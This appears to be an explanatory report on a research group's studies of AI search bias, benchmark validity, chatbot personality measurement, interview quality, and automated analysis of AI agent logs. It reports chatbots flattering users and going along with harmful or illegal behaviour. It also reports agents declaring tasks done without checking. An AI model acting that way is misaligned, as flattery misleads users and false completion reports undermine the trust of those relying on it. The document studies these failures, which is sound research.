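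A study in *Science* in March 2026 gives more direct evidence that chatbots tell people what they want to hear. It tested 11 leading AI systems and found that all were sycophantic to some degree, meaning too quick to agree with and flatter the user, according to O'Brien (2026), in *AI is giving bad advice to flatter users*. People also trusted and preferred chatbots more when they behaved this way. The chatbots tended to go along even with users who described harmful or illegal behaviour, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), which names Myra Cheng as the lead researcher. This makes Xiao's second statement more plausible for newer systems, but the study was about personal advice, and a chatbot that sides with a user in a quarrel may still give a balanced account of health care policy.

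Other work supports his concern about summaries. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers had picked summaries that drastically changed the tone, for example from negative to positive, so the experiment shows how much a distorted summary can sway people but little about how often summaries are distorted. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports on a study in which AI-written history summaries subtly shifted readers' opinions, even though the facts were accurate and the questions neutral. In that study the slant came from the model, whereas Xiao's explanation starts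 with the person asking.

### Faux Polyglot

The language of a question can also affect the answer. Two countries at war may publish very different accounts of the war, and a chatbot that reads both languages could in principle give users both sides. In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) tested whether models do so. Kenton Murray is also at Johns Hopkins. The paper appeared in 2025 at NAACL, a conference on language technology.

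They studied retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind the chatbots in the echo chamber experiments and many commercial AI search tools. It has two steps. In the retrieval step, an embedding model turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system then ranks the documents by cosine similarity:

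similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the document's. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the generation step, a language model uses the top documents to answer the question. If vectors captured only meaning, an article in Hindi would rank as high as its English translation.

To keep models from relying on what they had learned in training, the team made up two subjects, a festival on another planet and a war between two regions. They wrote two conflicting versions of the basic facts for each. In one version of the war, a branch of the ruling family was gaining too much power. In the other, the main family had strayed from the path of righteousness. The team used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the facts into stories and news articles, and Google Translate to translate them. The resulting 170 documents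 were divided evenly among English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. The team also wrote 43 questions and translated each into all five languages.

They tested retrieval with eight embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Voyage. On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the language of the question, compared with 20% in an even mix. This preference makes sense for a search engine, since most people want results they can read, but it is harder to defend when a language model will read the documents and reply in the user's language.

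For the generation step, the team gave each language model two conflicting documents and checked which one its answer drew on. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Cohere's Aya 23. Overall, 42% of answers came from the document in the language of the question and 30% from the one in another language. Only 9% used both, and 20% matched neither. The preference depended on the type of question:

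| Question | Same language | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a broad summary | 57% | 25% |
| Asks about a fact on which the documents conflict | 35% | 12% |
| Asks about a fact found in only one document | 41% | 40% |
| Asks the model to choose between two conflicting facts | 29% | 28% |
| Asks neutrally about the war | 45% | 34% |
| Asks for support for one side of the war | 43% | 36% |

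So the models could use the foreign document when a question was specifically about something in it, but users would have to know what it contained before they could ask. The team had included the leading questions about the war because people asked so many of them in the echo chamber experiments. These questions did not strengthen the language preference.

The 9% figure for answers using both documents depends heavily on how answers were scored. For summaries and questions about the war, software translated each answer into English and compared it with two reference answers, one from each document. An answer counted as using both documents if its similarity score was above 0.7 for each reference answer, or if the two scores were equal. A brief answer that mentioned both sides might not reach that threshold.

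When neither document was in the language of the question, the models tended to favour more widely used languages. They used English documents 49% of the time, German 44%, Chinese 42%, Hindi 41% and Arabic 40%. Most of the difference is between English and the other four, which are close together. Even a model built for Chinese by the company Moonshot used English sources slightly more often than Chinese ones for questions in Chinese (44% against 42%). The embedding models were less consistent. OpenAI's newer ones mostly favoured English as a second choice, but an older one and some of Voyage's favoured Arabic.

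The use of machine translation is a weakness of the design, because documents written by Arabic or Hindi speakers could differ from translated English in ways that affect both steps. Sharma and colleagues also left out languages with very little online text, such as Swahili, where the problem may be worse.

The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. A newer language model may be better at combining two accounts, but it cannot use a document that the retrieval step leaves out. Sharma and colleagues therefore suggested choosing documents for their variety of language and viewpoint as well as their similarity to the question. Users can already get around the problem by asking the same question in several languages, but the researchers thought this was too much work to expect of anyone.

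## Measuring models and studying people with AI: the group's work from 2024 to 2026

During the same period as the search studies, which examined AI's effects on people, Xiao returned to the question behind MetricEval of whether a score measures what people think it measures. MetricEval dealt with metrics, but benchmark designers also choose the tasks, the prompts and how to combine scores, often out of habit.

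### Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) treats a benchmark as a way to gather evidence about what a model can do. It adapts this idea from evidence-centered design, a method for building educational tests. Yu Lu Liu, then at McGill University and the Quebec AI institute Mila, was the first author, and her co-authors included Xiao and Liao.

Designers who follow Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (ECBD) start by stating what the benchmark is for, including which models it tests and how people should use the results. They then work through five modules, guided by a worksheet of 20 questions. In each module, they describe their choices, justify them, and support the justification with theory or experiments.

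Liu and colleagues completed the worksheet for three existing benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, relying only on the papers that introduced them. The results for HELM, the large collection of tests that Liao and Xiao had discussed in 2023, include these:

| Module | What designers must justify | What HELM's designers did |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Why these capabilities suit the benchmark's purpose, and how they define them | Defined accuracy as an umbrella term for accuracy-like metrics, which confuses the construct with its measurement |
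| Content | How the test items bring out evidence of each capability | Reused BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from real users, to measure social bias among other things, without saying why it suits that purpose |
| Adaptation | Why the prompts or training examples do not put some models at a disadvantage | Put the same five examples in the prompt for every model |
| Assembly | Why the selected items provide enough evidence | Used at most 1,000 items per dataset, without describing how they picked them |
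| Evidence | Why the scores, and the way of combining them, reflect the capability | Measured bias by counting words linked to demographic groups, without explaining the choice of groups |

The bias metric illustrates why the justifications matter. HELM's designers counted words such as the surname Gomez, which they linked to Hispanic people, and compared the counts for each group with an even split. If a model writes about a town and mentions 60 names from one group, 30 from another and 10 from a third, the text scores as biased, even if those are the groups' real shares of the town's population. An even split may be the right standard for some purposes, but the designers would have to say which. BoolQ is an especially odd source of evidence for this metric, because a yes or no answer does not refer to any group.

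A benchmark with missing explanations may still be valid, since its designers may have had good reasons that they left out of the paper. Liu and colleagues did not test whether people who use ECBD build better benchmarks. They warned that following it could be slow and expensive, and that designers might fill in the worksheet as a formality.

Schmidt Sciences supports Xiao's continuation of this work through its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. The plan is to analyse existing benchmarks with the statistics psychologists use on their tests, and to build an AI-powered toolkit for making new ones. Users would define their objectives, draw up a blueprint and assemble a benchmark to fit, roughly following the order of ECBD's modules. The toolkit could make the method much less work to use, though it would not help if an AI system wrote justifications that nobody checked.

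### Asking chatbots about their personality

Developers often give a chatbot a personality, such as a warm one for emotional support, and then need to check that users perceive it. One simple way is to have the chatbot fill in a personality questionnaire written for people. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the chatbot's answers match the personality users perceive. Huiqi Zou is at Johns Hopkins, and two of the co-authors, Pengda Wang and Tianjun Sun, are in Rice University's psychology department.

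The team built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o. They used adjectives such as "energetic" or "unenergetic" to instruct each chatbot to be extremely high or low on one of the "Big Five" personality traits. They also gave each one of five jobs, such as interviewing a job applicant or planning a trip. The chatbots filled in three standard questionnaires. Then 500 people each talked to one chatbot, usually for eight or nine turns, and rated its personality and their experience of using it.

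Scores on the three questionnaires correlated strongly with each other, at 0.85 to 0.88 on average, but matched users' ratings much less closely. In the job interviews, for example, chatbots told to be extraverted gave themselves 4.86 out of 5 for extraversion, and those told to be introverted gave themselves 1.32. Users rated the two groups 3.70 and 3.40. When answering the questionnaires, the chatbots may have done little more than repeat their instructions.

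Zou and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o to predict users' ratings from the conversations. Its predictions on conversations held back from training were closer to the users' ratings than the questionnaires were:

| Trait | Correlation of questionnaire answers with users' ratings | Correlation of trained model's predictions with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.20 | 0.28 |
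| Agreeableness | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Openness | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The questionnaire figures look less extreme when compared with those for people, whose self-ratings correlate at only about 0.36 with other people's ratings of them. Each chatbot was also rated by only one person, who answered three questions per trait, so the ratings were probably noisy. But by MetricEval's formula, if a user's rating had a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.9, the two could still correlate at up to 0.67. This is far above 0.20, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the result.

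The questionnaires were even worse at predicting whether people liked using the chatbot. The strongest correlation was 0.19, for agreeableness in the emotional support task. Users' own ratings of the chatbot's personality were much better predictors, with correlations as high as 0.76, for conscientiousness in travel planning. However, the same person gave both ratings, so someone who enjoyed the chat may have rated everything about the chatbot more highly.

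Zou and colleagues published the final version at COLM 2025, a conference on language models. They recommended judging a chatbot's personality from conversations in which it does its actual job. This approach is more expensive. The human study cost about $1,092, compared with $37 for the questionnaires. They tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and only one way of setting a personality.

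Two independent studies from 2025 support their conclusion without relying on users' impressions. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used 104 real queries, each with five possible responses. Earlier research with 681 people had linked many of these responses to particular values or personality traits. The team calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each response, and ranked the model's traits accordingly. Two personality questionnaires ranked the traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77, but their correlations with the response-based ranking were only 0.26 and 0.11. With only five traits to rank, correlations for single models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, so the averages are more informative. People's questionnaire scores, however, did help predict which responses they identified with.

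Song and colleagues also found a likely reason for the mismatch. The questionnaires' wording makes it obvious what they test, so a model can give consistent and socially desirable answers. When the team disguised the questions, the answers became less consistent.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with related behaviour, such as how the models wrote reference letters for men and women. Models with lower sexism scores tended to write more stereotyped letters, and the racism test had a similar problem. Jung and colleagues suggested that a blunt statement about women may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. They used only one task for each construct, so other tasks might give different results. The tests were also not fully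 reliable. When the team reversed the order of the answer options on the sexism test, one small model gave the same answer only 19% of the time.

Some researchers are more positive about these tests. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites earlier work supporting the view that personality tests for language models are valid and reliable, and Jung and colleagues mention a 2023 study that found this for 8 of 18 models. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as validity, since two questionnaires can agree with each other, as they did in Zou's study, and still poorly predict how a chatbot treats its users. Ratings by other AI systems may be a cheap alternative. In *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025), models playing friends or co-workers talked to a chatbot and then rated it, and their ratings were closer to human judgements than the chatbot's own answers were.

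### Simulating people from interviews

Social scientists would also like models to answer questionnaires as particular people, because recruiting participants is slow and expensive. But simulated people tend to be too alike. In *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by writing interview questions with the procedures psychologists use to develop personality tests, so that the answers would contain more of the language that reveals personality. A model then uses the interview to simulate the person.

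The team checked whether the simulated data was reliable, had the structure that personality theory predicts, and related to outcomes outside the questionnaire. Across three experiments, the interviews made the data more varied in a human-like way, and the simulations predicted behaviour linked to personality. According to *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026), a paper by another team, the method closely matched real personality profiles with GPT-4o.

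These results do not show that models can replace human participants. The method requires interviewing real people first, so it saves effort only if the same interviews are useful for many later studies. Reproducing a person's traits is also easier than predicting how they would react to something new, which many experiments test. The subtitle of *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) makes a similar objection, that interviews "elicit traits, not decision policies".

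Another reason for caution is that when Song and colleagues told models to play people from different demographic groups, the models' questionnaire answers shifted as real people's do, but their likely responses to everyday queries did not. Wang and colleagues' method may avoid this problem, because an interview contains far more information than a demographic label and they tested predictions of behaviour. But researchers would need to check the method against real participants for each new kind of question.

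### What makes an interview answer useful

Xiao's doctoral studies scored people's answers to chatbots on relevance, clarity, specificity and informativeness, and other researchers adopted similar measures, but it was unclear whether high-scoring answers were more useful for research. Jonathan Ivey and Anjalie Field, both at Johns Hopkins, tested this with Xiao in *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), using 343 interviews conducted by human researchers for 14 projects, on subjects ranging from drug shortages to school athletes.

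The team compared each of 16,940 answers with the results section of the paper that came out of the project. GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 5 how likely the answer was to have contributed to each finding, and the highest rating became the answer's quality score:

quality(e) = max over s of q(e, s)

Here e is the answer, s is a part of the results section, and q is the rating. An answer that scores 1, 2 and 5 against three findings gets a 5, because it only has to be useful for one of them. As a check, people with experience of analysing interviews rated 100 answers, and GPT-5.4's ratings matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched each other's.

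Ivey and colleagues then tested how well 10 proposed measures predicted quality. Each coefficient gives the change in quality, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in the measure when the others stay the same:

| Measure | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a research question of the study | 0.536 |
| Explains why something matters to the person | 0.137 |
| Specificity | 0.056 |
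| Length | 0.048 |
| Relevance to the question just asked | 0.039 |
| Goes beyond what the question supplied | 0.037 |
| Makes sense out of context | 0.016 |
| Average informativeness of the words | 0.009 |
| Length compared with the interviewer's question | 0.002 |
| Clarity | 0.001 |

The last three were not statistically significant. This casts some doubt on the quality index in Xiao's survey of gamers, which gave clarity the same weight as relevance or specificity. Total informativeness added nothing to what length already predicted, which fits its close link with word count in that survey.

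Clarity may still matter in online surveys, where some people type gibberish and no researcher is there to ask what they meant. A measure also cannot predict much if nearly every answer gets the same score. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), which compares interviews led by AI and by humans, almost every answer scored 5 for relevance.

The method itself partly accounts for the main result. A results section usually addresses the study's research questions, so answers about those questions are likely to match it. Ivey and colleagues reduced this problem by writing the research questions without information from the results. The same model rated both relevance and quality, so misreading an answer could raise or lower both scores. Relevance still ranked first when the team used Gemini 3.1 Pro or reworded the prompts, but each of those runs also used one model for both ratings. The team acknowledged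 that an unexpected answer that should have changed a study's direction would score badly if that study's researchers overlooked it.

The study has practical advice for people who build interview chatbots. Follow-up and direct questions drew some of the most useful answers, while answers to supportive remarks ranked near the bottom. The chatbots with active listening in Xiao's 2020 study relied heavily on such remarks. Supportive remarks might still build rapport that leads people to say more later in the interview, which an analysis of one answer at a time would miss.

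### Finding out why AI agents fail

Xiao has also helped apply qualitative research methods to AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks such as fixing software or shopping online. Benchmarks usually record whether an agent succeeded. People can find out why it succeeded or failed by reading its logs, but a single log may have hundreds of steps.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, automated grounded theory, a method from the 1960s in which researchers build categories from their data instead of starting with a list. Their system, AutoTraceGT, works as follows:

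1. A language model reads each log and labels what happens in a few words, with a quotation as evidence.
2. The system groups the labels from a batch of logs into categories.
3. It compares these with the categories it already has, merging them where possible and adding new ones where necessary.
4. It repeats this with new batches until two rounds in a row add very few categories, then writes an account of how the categories fit together.

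The team ran AutoTraceGT on more than 7,500 logs from six sets of tasks. For three of the sets, experts had already listed the ways agents fail. AutoTraceGT recovered 75% of these failure types for household tasks in a text-based world, 74% for questions that test general assistants, and 91% for online shopping. The lists had only 10 to 15 entries, so a few disputed matches could change these figures a lot. GPT-5 judged the matches, and a smaller model from the same family had produced the categories, so the two may have the same weaknesses.

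About 40% of AutoTraceGT's categories for the household and assistant tasks matched nothing on the experts' lists. Some are plausible discoveries, such as a category for agents that announce a change of plan but never carry it out. Lu and colleagues described only one such example for each set of tasks, so it is unclear how many of the others are useful. They recommended treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

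The categories can help identify specific problems. On web browsing tasks, agents that clicked a visible button were more likely to succeed, but those that clicked and then declared the job done without checking were more likely to fail. The team also used the categories to predict failure from part of a log, and this often worked better than simpler methods on browsing and software tasks. On customer service tasks, though, categories from a single prompt with a few examples did better with all four language models tested. Combining both sets of categories often gave the best predictions.

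*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, a 2026 paper by other researchers, presents a system that also builds categories of failure from logs, but sorts them under three fixed headings: the whole system, an agent's role, and the subject area. AutoTraceGT has no such headings, so it is freer to find unexpected patterns, but its results may be harder to compare across tasks.

### Group and workshops

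Zou and Ivey led their studies from Johns Hopkins, and Nikhil Sharma led the AI search studies there. Jie Gao, a co-author on AutoTraceGT, is also at the university. The paper's first author, Zhuoran Lu, is at Purdue University, and Schmidt Sciences helped fund the work.

Xiao also helps organise workshops that bring HCI and language technology researchers together. At CHI, he has worked with Liao and others on a series about human-centred evaluation and auditing of language models. He co-edited the proceedings of the third and fourth workshops on Bridging Human-Computer Interaction and Natural Language Processing, in 2024 and 2025. His fellow editors both times included Su Lin Blodgett, a co-author of ECBD, and Diyi Yang.
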